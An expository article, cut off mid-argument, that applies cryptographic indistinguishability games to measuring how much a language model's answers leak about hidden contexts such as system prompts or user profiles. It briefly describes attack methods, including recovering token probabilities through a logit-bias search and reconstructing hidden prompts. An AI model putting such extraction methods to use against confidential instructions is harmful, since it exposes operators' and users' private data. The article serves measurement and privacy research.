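# Indistinguishability games as tests of what a language model's outputs reveal about hidden inputs

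## The guessing game that defines secure encryption

An indistinguishability game tests whether the output of a process reveals which of two inputs produced it. A challenger secretly picks one of the inputs, runs the process on it and gives the output to an adversary, a person or program that guesses which input was used. If no adversary can guess noticeably better than by tossing a coin, the output reveals nothing useful about the choice. Cryptographers have defined secure encryption this way since the early 1980s. Researchers now play the same game with language models, where the hidden input may be a set of confidential instructions or a record from the training data.

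An encryption scheme consists of three algorithms. Key generation produces a random key, encryption turns a message into a scrambled string called the ciphertext, and decryption turns the ciphertext back into the message. In symmetric encryption, the sender and receiver share one secret key. In public-key encryption, the receiver publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt messages and keeps the decryption key secret.

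"Secure" is hard to define for such a scheme. *Symmetric Encryption*, a textbook chapter by Bellare and Rogaway, rejects the obvious definitions. It is not enough that nobody can work out the key, because an adversary might still read messages without it. It is also not enough that nobody can recover a whole message, because an adversary might still recover part of one. In the chapter's example, an investor sends a broker a string of bits, one per stock, with 1 for "buy" and 0 for "sell". The first bit reveals the decision on the first stock, and the sum of the bits reveals how many stocks the investor is buying. A list of forbidden leaks could grow forever, so the guessing game replaces it with a single test.

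### How the game runs

The standard version is IND-CPA, short for indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack. "Chosen-plaintext" means that the adversary can obtain encryptions of messages that it made up itself. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (2000), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, the full version of a 1997 conference paper, set out a form of the game that they call find-then-guess. For symmetric encryption it goes as follows:

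1. The challenger runs key generation and keeps the key to itself.
2. The adversary sends the challenger messages and gets back an encryption of each. It can choose each message in the light of the ciphertexts it has already seen.
3. The adversary picks two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
4. The challenger tosses a fair coin to get the hidden bit b, which is 0 or 1. It encrypts m_b and sends back the result, the challenge ciphertext.
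5. The adversary may ask for further encryptions, including encryptions of m₀ and m₁ themselves.
6. The adversary announces a guess, b′, and wins if b′ = b.

In the public-key version, the challenger publishes the encryption key at the start, so the adversary can encrypt messages itself in steps 2 and 5.

The game is deliberately designed to favor the adversary, which knows the algorithms, wrote both candidate messages, and lacks only the key and the result of the coin toss. It only has to tell which of the two messages was encrypted. If it cannot do that, it also cannot do harder tasks such as recovering an unknown message. The only restriction is that the two messages must be the same length, because encryption ordinarily does not hide length. Otherwise, an adversary could submit a one-word message and a novel-length one, and win by looking at the size of the ciphertext.

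In a variant called left-or-right, the adversary submits many pairs of messages, and the challenger uses the same hidden bit throughout to encrypt either the left message of every pair or the right message of every pair. Bellare and colleagues proved that having q pairs instead of one can multiply the adversary's success, on the scale defined below, by at most q. They also constructed an artificial scheme to show that the gap can be real. Each time it encrypts, the scheme has a 1 in q chance of sending the message unencrypted. An adversary with one pair benefits from this flaw about one time in q, while an adversary with q pairs has at least a 63% chance of seeing an unencrypted message. Any statement about security therefore needs to include how many outputs the adversary sees, because omitting this number can make a badly broken scheme look nearly sound.

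### Advantage

Blind guessing wins half the time, so a success rate of 50% should count as nothing. Cryptographers rescale the success rate accordingly and call the result the adversary's advantage:

advantage = 2 · Pr[b′ = b] − 1

Coin-tossing gives 0 and certainty gives 1. An adversary that guesses right 75% of the time has an advantage of 0.5.

There is a second way to write the same quantity. Because the coin is fair, the chance of a correct guess is the average of two chances: that the adversary answers 1 when b is 1, and that it answers 0 when b is 0. The chance of answering 0 is one minus the chance of answering 1, and a line of algebra then gives

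advantage = Pr[b′ = 1 when b = 1] − Pr[b′ = 1 when b = 0]

If we treat the game as a medical test for the condition "b = 1", the advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. An adversary that always answers 1 has a true positive rate of 100%, but its false positive rate is also 100%, so its advantage is zero.

Some authors report the excess over one half without doubling it, so a perfect adversary scores 0.5. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, already measured success as the margin over the best blind guess, which is half the value defined above when the blind guess is a coin toss. Anyone comparing figures from different papers has to check which convention each uses. Below, "advantage" always means the doubled value.

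### How small is small enough

The one-time pad, which combines each bit of the message with a fresh random bit of key, holds even adversaries with unlimited computing power to an advantage of exactly zero. It requires a key as long as all the data it will ever protect, which is rarely practical. Schemes with short keys cannot achieve this, if only because an adversary with unlimited time could try every key. Definitions for such schemes therefore cover only adversaries with feasible amounts of computing power, and allow an extremely small advantage.

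There are two ways to make "feasible" and "extremely small" precise, and the traditional one is asymptotic. Key generation takes as input a security parameter k, such as the key length, and the scheme becomes harder to break as k grows. A scheme is secure if every adversary whose running time is at most polynomial in k has a negligible advantage, meaning one that eventually shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in k. For example, 2⁻ᵏ is negligible, but 1/k¹⁰ is not, even though it also approaches zero. Polynomials are a convenient dividing line because an adversary that makes a polynomial number of attempts, each with a negligible chance of success, still has only a negligible chance of succeeding overall.

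The asymptotic definition describes what happens as k grows without limit, not at any particular k, so a scheme can satisfy it and still be breakable at the key length somebody actually uses. Bellare and colleagues addressed this for symmetric encryption with an approach called concrete security. They fixed the adversary's running time, the number of encryptions it may request and the total amount of ciphertext it may see, then bounded the largest advantage any adversary can reach within those constraints. They kept encryption requests separate from running time because attackers typically find it harder to obtain genuine message-ciphertext pairs than to compute on their own machines.

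Bellare and Rogaway work through an example with AES, a widely used cipher that scrambles blocks of 128 bits. A sender encrypts 2³⁰ messages of one kilobyte each, which is about a terabyte in all, or 2³⁶ blocks. The sender uses counter mode with a random starting point, in which AES encrypts successive counter values and the results are combined with the message bit by bit. If the best attack on AES itself is a birthday attack, which exploits chance repetitions and whose success grows with the square of the number of blocks, then the adversary's advantage is at most 1.5 × 2⁷² / 2¹²⁸. This is below 2⁻⁵⁵, or about one in 36 quadrillion. If the sender encrypts 2⁶⁴ blocks instead, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The asymptotic definition provides neither of these results. The concrete figure still depends on the assumption about AES.

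### Semantic security

The game tests whether an eavesdropper can tell two messages apart. People want a broader guarantee from encryption, that an eavesdropper learns nothing at all about the message, and Goldwasser and Micali also formalised this. Their 1982 paper criticised the public-key schemes of the day, which relied on trapdoor functions. Anyone can compute such a function, but only the holder of a secret can reverse it. Goldwasser and Micali compared it to a handkerchief over the face, which partly hides a person's identity, though close friends will still recognise the wearer and a stranger can see height and hair colour. Similarly, a function can be hard to reverse in general but easy to reverse for special messages such as English sentences, or it can reveal half the bits of a message while protecting the rest.

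*Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) introduced semantic security, which requires that anything an adversary can efficiently compute about a message from its ciphertext, it could also compute without the ciphertext. The paper explains this by comparing two games. In the first, the challenger draws a message from a known distribution, and the adversary guesses some fact about it without seeing anything. In the second, the adversary chooses the fact, receives an encryption of the message, and then guesses. The scheme is semantically secure if seeing the ciphertext improves the adversary's chance of guessing correctly by at most a negligible amount. The first game provides the baseline. If nine messages in ten are "no", an adversary that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time, so the same score with the ciphertext is no evidence of a leak. Claude Shannon's older notion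 of perfect secrecy applies the same comparison to adversaries with unlimited computing power.

The two definitions are equivalent. Goldwasser and Micali proved in 1984 that a scheme which passes the guessing game is semantically secure, and Micali, Rackoff and Sloan later proved the full equivalence. *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited* (Dodis and Ruhl, 1999) gives a short proof.

Suppose first that an adversary can tell encryptions of m₀ and m₁ apart. If a sender picks one of these two messages with equal probability, guessing which one was sent without seeing the ciphertext succeeds half the time. This adversary does better by using the ciphertext, so the scheme is not semantically secure.

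Conversely, a program that can guess some fact about messages from their ciphertexts can be used to play the guessing game. Suppose the program is right 95% of the time, where blind guessing would reach 90%. The player draws two messages at random from the same distribution, submits them, and runs the program on the challenge ciphertext. If the program's answer fits exactly one of the two messages, the player chooses that message. If it fits both or neither, the player guesses at random. The answer fits the encrypted message 95% of the time, but it fits the other message at most 90% of the time, because that message played no part in producing the ciphertext. The player's chance of winning exceeds one half by half the difference between these rates, so it is at least 52.5%, an advantage of at least 0.05. In general, a gain of ε over blind guessing gives the player an advantage of at least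 ε.

The player has to check the program's answer against both messages, so Dodis and Ruhl restrict their proof to facts whose values the player can verify efficiently. Goldwasser and Micali allowed any fact, even one that no computer could calculate, and needed a longer argument.

This equivalence is the main reason to take such a simple game seriously. A contest over one hidden bit covers every kind of partial information, including the investor's first stock and the sum of the investor's bits, but only because the definition requires adversaries to fail on every pair of messages they could come up with. Their failure on one particular pair is weak evidence that they would fail on others.

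### Why the same message must not always give the same ciphertext

Suppose a public-key scheme is deterministic, so encrypting the same message with the same key always produces the same ciphertext. The adversary submits m₀ and m₁, encrypts both itself with the public key, and checks which result matches the challenge. It wins every time, for an advantage of 1, without reversing the encryption or learning anything about the secret key. Goldwasser and Micali pointed out that RSA fails the game for this reason when used as a plain deterministic function, however hard that function may be to reverse.

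A deterministic scheme is insecure even if the encryption key stays secret, because the adversary can request an encryption of m₀ in step 5 and compare it with the challenge ciphertext. Bellare and Rogaway describe a missile command that only ever sends "fire" or "don't fire". If the encryption is deterministic, an observer who sees a ciphertext and then a missile launch can read every later order.

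The ciphertext for a given message therefore has to vary. Goldwasser and Micali's own scheme uses coin tosses to do this, encrypting one bit of the message at a time. The public key consists of a number n, the product of two secret primes, and a number y that is not a square modulo n (in arithmetic that keeps only remainders after division by n) but passes an easy test that many non-squares fail. To encrypt a 0, the sender picks a random x and transmits x² modulo n. To encrypt a 1, the sender transmits y·x² modulo n. The receiver knows the primes and can easily tell squares from non-squares; the scheme's security rests on the assumption that nobody else can do so efficiently. If an adversary encrypts m₀ itself, the result will almost certainly differ from the challenge whichever message the challenger chose, so comparing the two doesn't help. The ciphertext is much longer than the message,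 because each bit becomes a number about as long as n.

A scheme can vary its output and still be insecure, though. Some schemes use a counter in place of coin tosses, and Bellare and Rogaway show how one of them fails. The scheme flips the bits of each message's first block wherever the counter has a 1, then encrypts the result. The adversary can predict the counter, so it has the message 0 encrypted when the counter is 0 and submits the pair 0 and 1 when the counter reaches 1. If the challenger picks 1, the counter and the message cancel out, the cipher receives 0 again, and the same encrypted block appears a second time. The block is different if the challenger picks 0, so the adversary always guesses correctly and its advantage is again 1.

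A language model's output also usually varies from run to run. The model uses its context, which is all the text it receives, including parts that the reader of the answer cannot see, to compute a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The software then draws one at random, appends it to the context and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely candidates, and at a temperature of zero the software always takes the most likely one. Nobody designed this randomness to hide the context.

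## The same game with a language model in place of the cipher

To play the game with a language model, the challenger replaces encryption with the model's ordinary way of answering and the two messages with two contexts. Suppose an assistant answers email for its user and has a profile of the user in its context. A landlord who writes to the user sees only the replies. Two versions of the profile differ in one line, which says either that the user once filed for bankruptcy or that the user never did. The game tests whether the landlord can tell from the replies which version the assistant had, even if money never comes up.

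1. Someone fixes two contexts, c₀ and c₁, that differ only in the sensitive attribute.
2. The challenger tosses a fair coin to get the hidden bit b, and gives the model the context c_b for the rest of the game.
3. The adversary sends a question. The challenger runs the model on c_b and the question, and sends back the response.
4. They repeat step 3 until the adversary has k responses. The adversary can choose each question in the light of earlier responses.
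5. The adversary announces a guess, b′, and wins if b′ = b.

A "question" here is any input, including an email from a landlord. Advantage has the same definition as before.

As a running example, suppose the assistant opens a reply with a formal greeting 60% of the time if the profile records a bankruptcy (c₁) and 50% of the time if it doesn't (c₀), and the replies are otherwise alike. An adversary that sees one reply and guesses "bankruptcy" whenever it opens with a formal greeting has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 50%, so its advantage is 0.10.

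The game does not require a cipher. *Bayes Security* (Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues, 2020) studies it for any process that turns a secret into a random output, such as a web browser whose encrypted traffic depends on the page its user visits. The paper shows that when the adversary picks the two secrets, the game is a version of IND-CPA.

### Choosing the two contexts

The meaning of the result depends on who picks the pair in step 1. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) sorts guessing games about training data by this choice, and its categories carry over to prompts. If the challenger draws the pair at random, say from a collection of real profiles, the advantage measures the average risk. If somebody outside the game supplies the pair, it measures the risk for that pair. If the adversary picks the pair, as in the encryption game, it measures the worst-case risk.

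The average advantage can be low even when some pairs are easy to distinguish. If one pair in twenty is perfectly distinguishable and the other nineteen are indistinguishable, the average advantage is 0.05, but an adversary that picks its own pair has an advantage of 1. The worst case is harder to find. There are about 50 million pairs of four-digit PINs, so an experimenter who tries a few hundred can only report the worst pair among those.

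The game must also restrict an adversary that picks the pair, just as the encryption game required two messages of the same length. *Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterpart for prompts. It describes a system that disguises sensitive items, such as card numbers and salaries, before a prompt goes to a model that somebody else runs. In its game, the adversary submits two prompts and receives the disguised version of one of them, so the game tests the disguise and doesn't involve a model's answer. A "leakage function" specifies everything about a prompt that the disguised version may reveal, and the challenger rejects any pair for which this function gives different results. If the system blanks out ages, for example, the function turns "My age is 26" into "My age is []". Two prompts that differ only in the age then form a valid pair, but a prompt about age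 and a prompt about salary do not. If the system encrypts the items instead, the function might also include their lengths.

The game needs a similar rule when it is played with a language model. The experimenter has to decide in advance what the answers may depend on, and keep that the same in both contexts. If c₁ contains an instruction to reply in French and c₀ does not, the adversary wins immediately, but only because the assistant did what its operator wanted.

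*Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) offers a template for games about training data in which the experimenter either fixes each random ingredient or redraws it for every game. Each combination measures a different kind of leakage. The email assistant game requires the same choice for the rest of the user's profile. If the profile is fixed, the advantage measures how much the replies reveal about that particular user's bankruptcy. If the challenger draws a new profile for every game, the advantage is an average over users, and the adversary doesn't know what else the profile contains. A lower advantage in the second version may come from that missing knowledge, so it doesn't show that the bankruptcy has a smaller effect on the replies.

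### Priors and baselines

The fair coin in step 2 gives each context a prior probability of one half. Real secrets are rarely so balanced, and an uneven prior gives blind guessing a head start. Salem and colleagues use a general formula that removes it:

advantage = (s − G) / (1 − G)

Here s is the adversary's success rate and G is the baseline, the success rate of the best guess from prior knowledge alone. The advantage is 0 if the responses add nothing and 1 if the adversary is always right. With a fair coin, G is one half and the formula reduces to 2s − 1. The original formula also works for secrets with more than two values. If the secret is a random decimal digit, G is 0.1, and an adversary that names the right digit 55% of the time has an advantage of 0.45/0.9 = 0.5.

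A game with a lopsided prior can miss a leak. Suppose the landlord receives 100 replies and 65 of them have formal greetings, an outcome about 57 times as likely with the bankruptcy as without it. Starting from even odds, the landlord should now be 98% sure of a bankruptcy. But if only 1% of users have been bankrupt, the landlord starts from odds of 1 to 99, reaches only 57 to 99, or about 37%, and should still guess "no". The replies carry the same evidence in both cases, but with the realistic prior the landlord would have guessed "no" without them too, so the game would not count this round as a sign of a leak.

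The even prior is therefore the cautious choice. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues proved that, for any number of secrets and any prior, the best adversary's advantage under the general formula is at most its advantage in the fair-coin game with the two most distinguishable secrets. If no two PINs can be told apart with an advantage above 0.1, then no adversary can name a random four-digit PIN more than about 10% of the time. The true figure may be far lower, because the bound allows for the possibility that every secret is as exposed as the two most distinguishable ones.

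### Guessing a fact about the context

The game with two contexts tests a single contrast. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, define a broader version, the predicate inference game, in which the adversary guesses a yes-or-no fact about the context. A predicate φ is a function that returns 1 for every context in which the answer is yes, and 0 for every other context. "The profile records a bankruptcy" is a predicate. The game also requires a distribution **C** over contexts, a distribution **M** over models, a set 𝒫 of permitted questions and a number of questions k. It runs as follows:

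1. The challenger draws a model M from **M** and, independently, a context c from **C**.
2. The adversary picks a question pᵢ from 𝒫. The challenger draws a response rᵢ from M, given pᵢ and c, and sends it to the adversary. They do this k times.
3. The adversary announces a guess, b′, which is 0 or 1.
4. The adversary wins if b′ = φ(c).

The distribution over models covers cases where the adversary isn't sure which version of a model is running. If the adversary does know, **M** contains just one model.

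The hidden bit is now φ(c), and its prior is the share of contexts in **C** for which the answer is yes. If **C** is a fair coin toss between c₀ and c₁, and φ is 1 only for c₁, this is the two-context game again. A wider **C** makes the game more realistic but its result harder to interpret. If profiles with a bankruptcy also tend to mention a debt counsellor, the adversary can win by detecting traces of the counsellor in the replies, even if the bankruptcy line has no effect on them. A landlord who wants to know about the bankruptcy can use either source, but an experimenter who wants to measure the effect of that one line needs the matched pair.

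The set of permitted questions matters at least as much. If 𝒫 contains every possible question, the adversary can ask what the profile says, and the game partly tests whether the model refuses to answer. Fairoze and colleagues suggest varying 𝒫 from a single request, such as "generate a story", to a category, such as requests for random numbers, to no restriction. If 𝒫 contains only harmless requests, the game tests what the model reveals in answers it has no reason to refuse.

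The adversary knows the model and the distribution **C**, but not which context the challenger drew. It can therefore practise beforehand by giving the public version of the model contexts it has written and recording the responses. The limit k applies only to questions it sends to the deployment that holds the secret, so the adversary can be well prepared even when k is small.

An attribute with more than two values can be split into several predicates. For m values, log₂ m predicates (rounded up) are enough, so a decimal digit takes four.

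### What the adversary sees

The number of responses the guesser sees varies. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025), a paper about reconstructing hidden prompts, describes two situations. When several computers share the work of running a model, the last one in the chain may see a single output from a stranger's prompt. A user of a web service with a hidden system prompt can send many questions and collect the answers. Some experiments instead show the guesser two texts per round and ask it to choose between them, as *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) does in one of its tests.

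Some services also return the probabilities that the model assigned to tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its response. Even an interface that reports few of these probabilities can allow a caller to work out others. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) considers an interface that reports only the most likely token's probability but lets the caller add a bonus to any token's score. The caller searches for the smallest bonus that moves a chosen token into first place, halving the range of possible values with each request. That bonus shows how far the token's score was behind the leader's, which lets the caller calculate the token's probability.

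An adversary that sees only text has to infer from a handful of greetings whether the underlying rate is 60% or 50%. If the first token of the reply determines the greeting, an adversary that sees probabilities can read the rate directly and win every time. Any difference larger than the interface's precision gives it an advantage of 1. A low advantage in a text-only game therefore doesn't show that hidden inputs are protected in a service that also returns probabilities.

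Having the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, also helps the adversary, even if the deployment returns only text. The adversary sees the same responses as everyone else, but it can run the model privately on c₀ and c₁ and calculate how probable each response was under either context. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* points out that vendors such as Qwen and DeepSeek publish the weights of models they also offer as a web service, so an adversary could realistically have them. Fairoze and colleagues give their adversary only text, and they treat their results as a lower bound on what an adversary with more access could achieve.

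### The best possible guess

We can work out how well an ideal adversary could do, starting with one response to one question. Let P₀(r) be the probability that the model gives the response r when the context is c₀, and P₁(r) the probability when the context is c₁. Each is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in r, with each token conditioned on those before it.

Any fixed strategy amounts to a list, A, of the responses to which the adversary answers 1. Its true positive rate is the total probability of the list under P₁, and its false positive rate is the total under P₀. The advantage is the difference:

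advantage = Σ [P₁(r) − P₀(r)], summed over the responses r in A

Each response on the list adds its own difference to the sum, so the adversary does best by including every response whose difference is positive and leaving out every response whose difference is negative. This means answering 1 exactly when P₁(r) is greater than P₀(r), which amounts to picking the context that makes the response more likely. Adding coin tosses to the strategy doesn't help, because the advantage of a randomised strategy is an average of the advantages of several lists, and no list has a larger advantage than this one.

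The sum of all the positive differences is the total variation distance between P₀ and P₁, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give the same event. It also equals half the sum of the absolute differences, because both distributions add up to 1 and so the positive and negative differences cancel. The total variation distance is therefore the largest advantage an adversary can get from one response. *Lower bounds for trace reconstruction* (2018) states the same fact using the best test's two error rates, which add up to one minus the total variation distance. In the greeting example, the adversary misses 40% of bankruptcies and raises a false alarm in 50% of the other cases, so the error rates add up to 0.90.

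This limit applies to every adversary, including one with unlimited computing power. Processing the response, such as by counting words, translating the text or feeding it to another model, cannot increase the total variation distance, provided that whoever does so has no other information about the context. Looking at only one feature may lose information. If the replies also differed in length or vocabulary, an adversary using the full text could have an advantage above 0.10, and the greeting alone would give only a lower bound on the best possible advantage.

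At a temperature of zero, the same context and question should always produce the same response, so the two distributions are either identical or don't overlap. The best advantage from any one question is then either 0 or 1. Randomness in the output can make a difference between the contexts harder to detect. For example, a formal greeting is weaker evidence for c₁ when c₀ also produces a formal greeting half the time.

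### How the advantage grows with more responses

With k responses, the adversary can treat the whole set as one long response and apply the same rule. If the assistant starts afresh with each email, the responses are independent once the context is fixed, so their probabilities multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a running total:

score = Σ log [P₁(rᵢ) / P₀(rᵢ)], summed over the k responses

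Each probability is for the response to the question the adversary asked. The adversary guesses 1 if the score is positive. This is a likelihood-ratio test, and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test has a higher true positive rate at the same false positive rate. The probability of choosing each question cancels in the ratio because the adversary follows the same procedure whichever context the model has.

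In the greeting example, a formal greeting adds log(0.6/0.5), or about 0.182, to the score, and an informal one adds log(0.4/0.5), or about −0.223. Over 100 replies, the score is positive when more than 55 greetings are formal. The expected number of formal greetings is 60 with the bankruptcy and 50 without it, and the actual number typically differs from this by about five. More than 55 greetings are formal 82% of the time with the bankruptcy and 14% of the time without it, so the adversary guesses correctly about 84% of the time, for an advantage of 0.69.

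| Replies | Guess "bankruptcy" if at least this many are formal | True positive rate | False positive rate | Correct guesses | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 50% | 55% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 6 | 63% | 38% | 63% | 0.26 |
| 100 | 56 | 82% | 14% | 84% | 0.69 |
| 400 | 221 | 98% | 2% | 98% | 0.96 |

At first the advantage grows roughly with the square root of the number of replies, and then it levels off as it approaches 1. But the advantage from one reply doesn't determine how quickly it grows. A different assistant might always give the same greeting, but use a certain phrase in 10% of its replies if the profile records a bankruptcy, and never otherwise. One reply again gives an advantage of 0.10, but now a single appearance of the phrase proves that the profile records a bankruptcy. After k replies the advantage is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which is 0.65 after 10 replies and above 0.9999 after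 100.

Canonne, Kamath and colleagues (2018) describe the same contrast in general terms in *The Structure of Optimal Private Tests for Simple Hypotheses*. Two coins whose chances of heads are close to one half and differ by α take about 1/α² tosses to tell apart. If an event has probability α under one distribution and never happens under the other, telling the distributions apart takes about 1/α observations. The paper counts two distributions as distinguished once the advantage reaches two thirds. Reaching that advantage takes about 90 replies with the greetings and 11 with the phrase.

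The quantity that does predict the number of responses is the squared Hellinger distance:

H² = ½ Σ (√P₁(r) − √P₀(r))², summed over all responses r

The number of responses needed is within a constant factor of 1/H². H² is about 0.005 for the greetings and about 0.05 for the phrase, a tenfold difference that total variation distance does not show. H² also gives limits on the advantage without a full calculation. *Secure Distributed Hypothesis Testing* (2026) uses inequalities which imply that the best advantage from k independent responses lies between 1 − (1 − H²)ᵏ and √(1 − (1 − H²)²ᵏ). For 100 greetings, these limits are 0.40 and 0.80, and the true advantage is 0.69.

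An experimenter who knows only a, the best advantage from one response, can still put an upper limit on the advantage from k independent responses. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues proved that it is at most 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ. In the telltale phrase example, the advantage equals this limit, so no tighter limit is possible without further information. To guarantee an advantage below 0.1 after a thousand responses, a would have to be about 0.0001, which few experiments could measure.

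Extra responses can also change which pair of contexts is easiest to distinguish. In an example from Chatzikokolakis and colleagues with four secrets and three possible outputs, two pairs of secrets are equally easy to distinguish from one output, each with an advantage of 0.40. After two outputs, the advantage is 0.56 for one pair and 0.64 for the other, which includes a secret that sometimes produces an output that no other secret produces. An experimenter who uses single responses to search for the easiest pair may therefore choose the wrong one.

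### When many contexts share the same answer

Multiplying probabilities across responses is correct when the adversary is choosing between two fully specified contexts, but in the predicate inference game many contexts can share the same answer. The adversary that Fairoze and colleagues describe as optimal uses its practice queries to estimate each response's average probability over all contexts with a given answer. It then multiplies these averages over the k responses and picks the answer with the larger product. For more than one response, this is exact only if each answer corresponds to a single context. All k responses come from the same context, so the exact method is to multiply within each context first and then average over the contexts.

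The order of averaging and multiplying can make a big difference. Suppose that half the profiles with a bankruptcy always lead to a formal greeting and the other half never do, while every profile without one leads to a formal greeting half the time. The average rate over profiles is 50% either way, so the product of averages is the same for both answers, and an adversary that relies on it can only guess. The exact method works because ten replies to one user with a bankruptcy must all have the same kind of greeting. Without a bankruptcy, this happens only about once in 500 games, so the advantage is above 0.99. With only one reply, any adversary would have an advantage of zero.

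The limit 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ applies to two specific contexts, where the responses are independent. It would also fail here if a were the advantage from the averaged distributions, which is zero.

### Calculating the distance from a model's weights

For a real model, nobody can list every possible response and add up the differences. Sampling gets around this if the weights are available, because the total variation distance can be rewritten as an average over responses from one of the contexts:

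total variation distance = average of max(0, 1 − P₀(r)/P₁(r)), for r drawn from P₁

The experimenter generates a response r under c₁, then runs the same text through the model under both contexts to get P₁(r) and P₀(r). If the response is more likely under c₁, the experimenter records 1 − P₀(r)/P₁(r), and otherwise records zero. The estimate is the average over many responses. In the greeting example, a formal greeting scores 1 − 0.5/0.6, or one sixth, and an informal one scores zero. Formal greetings appear in 60% of replies under c₁, so the average is 0.10, which is the correct value.

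*Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data* (Canonne and Rubinfeld, 2014) showed that access to probabilities as well as samples makes this kind of estimate efficient. *Efficient Distance Approximation for Structured High-Dimensional Distributions via Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues, 2020) extended the result to approximate probabilities. Every recorded score lies between 0 and 1, so keeping the error to at most ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, however long the responses are. For an error of 0.01, that is roughly ten thousand samples. The probabilities have to reflect the deployment's temperature and other sampling settings, since these change the distribution of responses.

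Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that without the probabilities, comparing two arbitrary distributions over strings takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the strings. An experimenter who sees only text therefore has to choose a particular adversary, such as a trained classifier, and measure how often it wins. The adversary's true advantage can't exceed the total variation distance, but it may be much smaller, because a classifier can miss differences between the distributions.

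The sampling method also works for several responses. The experimenter draws k responses under c₁, multiplies their probabilities under each context, and scores the whole set as if it were one response. If each question depends on earlier answers, the experimenter must use the adversary's procedure to choose questions while generating the set. The result is the best advantage anyone can get by choosing questions that way, and a different choice of questions may reveal more.

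## Where the comparison with encryption breaks down

The guessing game is easy to play with a language model, but the result is harder to interpret because cryptographers' security claims rely on things a model lacks: a secret key, randomness chosen to hide the message, an adjustable level of protection, and an argument that limits how well any feasible adversary can do. A model's answers are also supposed to be useful to whoever reads them, unlike ciphertext, which should be useless to anyone without the key.

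### The reader is also the adversary

With encryption, the receiver has the decryption key and can read a message that looks like noise to an eavesdropper, so secrecy and usefulness don't conflict.

With the email assistant, the landlord is both the intended reader of the reply and the person who might work out from it that the user once went bankrupt. Any information the reply gives the landlord is also available for that inference. *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) described the same problem for statistical databases, which answer questions about a population and are meant to protect the people in it. The analysts who use the database are also its potential adversaries, and "there is no decryption key to set them apart".

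A secret key can help hide a prompt if the adversary is not the person reading the answer. For example, a company that sends a prompt to a model in someone else's data centre may want to hide it from the data centre's owner. The company can disguise the prompt with the key and undo the disguise when the answer comes back. This doesn't work when the adversary is the intended reader, because the reader has to be able to understand the answer.

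### Sampling does not hide the context

At a temperature of zero, a model with published weights resembles a deterministic public-key scheme. An adversary with a copy of the model runs it on both candidate contexts and checks which output matches the answer it received. If the two outputs differ at all, the adversary's advantage is 1. The same attack works at any temperature if the adversary knows the seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws.

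Without the seed, the adversary faces real uncertainty, but of a different kind than in encryption. In Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, an encrypted 0 is always a square and an encrypted 1 never is. The two sets of ciphertexts don't overlap, so the total variation distance between their distributions is 1, and an adversary with unlimited computing power would always win. The coin tosses protect the message only because nobody knows how to tell the sets apart efficiently without the secret primes. With a language model, anyone who has the weights can easily compare the answer's probabilities under the two contexts. Against such an adversary, sampling protects the context only to the extent that both contexts produce the same answers.

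The overlap depends on the temperature. Suppose the first token of a reply determines whether the greeting is formal or informal, and the formal one has a probability of 60% with the bankruptcy in the input and 45% without it. At a temperature of 1, one reply gives an advantage of 0.15. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities flatten to about 55% and 47%, and the advantage falls to 0.08. At a temperature of 0, the assistant always greets formally with the bankruptcy and never without it, so the advantage is 1. Raising the temperature reduces this leak but also makes every other word choice more random, which makes the replies worse.

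### A useful answer depends on the prompt

A model that met the cryptographic standard for every pair of prompts would be useless. Suppose the prompt is either "What is 2 + 2?" or "What is 2 + 3?", and an adversary guesses the second whenever the model answers 5. If the model gets each question right 99% of the time, the adversary's advantage is at least 0.98. More generally, if no adversary can distinguish two questions with different correct answers with an advantage above a, the model's error rates on them add up to at least 1 − a. For 100 questions with 100 different answers and an advantage of at most 0.01 for every pair, the model's average accuracy would be below 2%.

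It might seem enough to require indistinguishability only for prompts that are nearly the same, such as those that differ in one word. This doesn't help, because of the triangle inequality: the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through other points. Start with a request for a lasagne recipe, p₀, and change one word at a time until it has become a request to translate a contract, pₙ. Some of the prompts along the way will be gibberish, but that doesn't matter. Pick any adversary, and let qᵢ be the probability that it answers 1 when it sees the model's response to pᵢ. Then

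|qₙ − q₀| ≤ |q₁ − q₀| + |q₂ − q₁| + … + |qₙ − qₙ₋₁|

The left side is the size of the adversary's advantage for the recipe and the contract, and each term on the right is the size for two neighbouring prompts. If every neighbouring pair allows an advantage of at most a, the recipe and the contract allow at most n·a, where n is the number of steps. With 200 steps and a = 0.0001, that is 0.02. If a is negligible and n is polynomial in the security parameter, n·a is also negligible. No feasible reader, including the people who asked for them, could then tell the recipe from the translation.

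Cryptographers call this a hybrid argument and normally use it to prove that schemes are secure. Used in reverse, it shows that if readers can tell the two responses apart with an advantage of 0.98, at least one of the 200 single-word changes must allow an advantage of 0.0049 or more. A useful model's responses therefore have to reveal some small changes to its prompt.

### Dwork's impossibility argument

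In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a database that they couldn't learn without it. This goal is semantic security with a database in place of the ciphertext, and Dwork proved in 2006 that no useful database can achieve it.

In her example, a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone who already knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can use the database to work out Gross's exact height, but would learn relatively little without it. This works even if Gross isn't in the database.

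The general proof constructs a similar piece of side information for any useful database:

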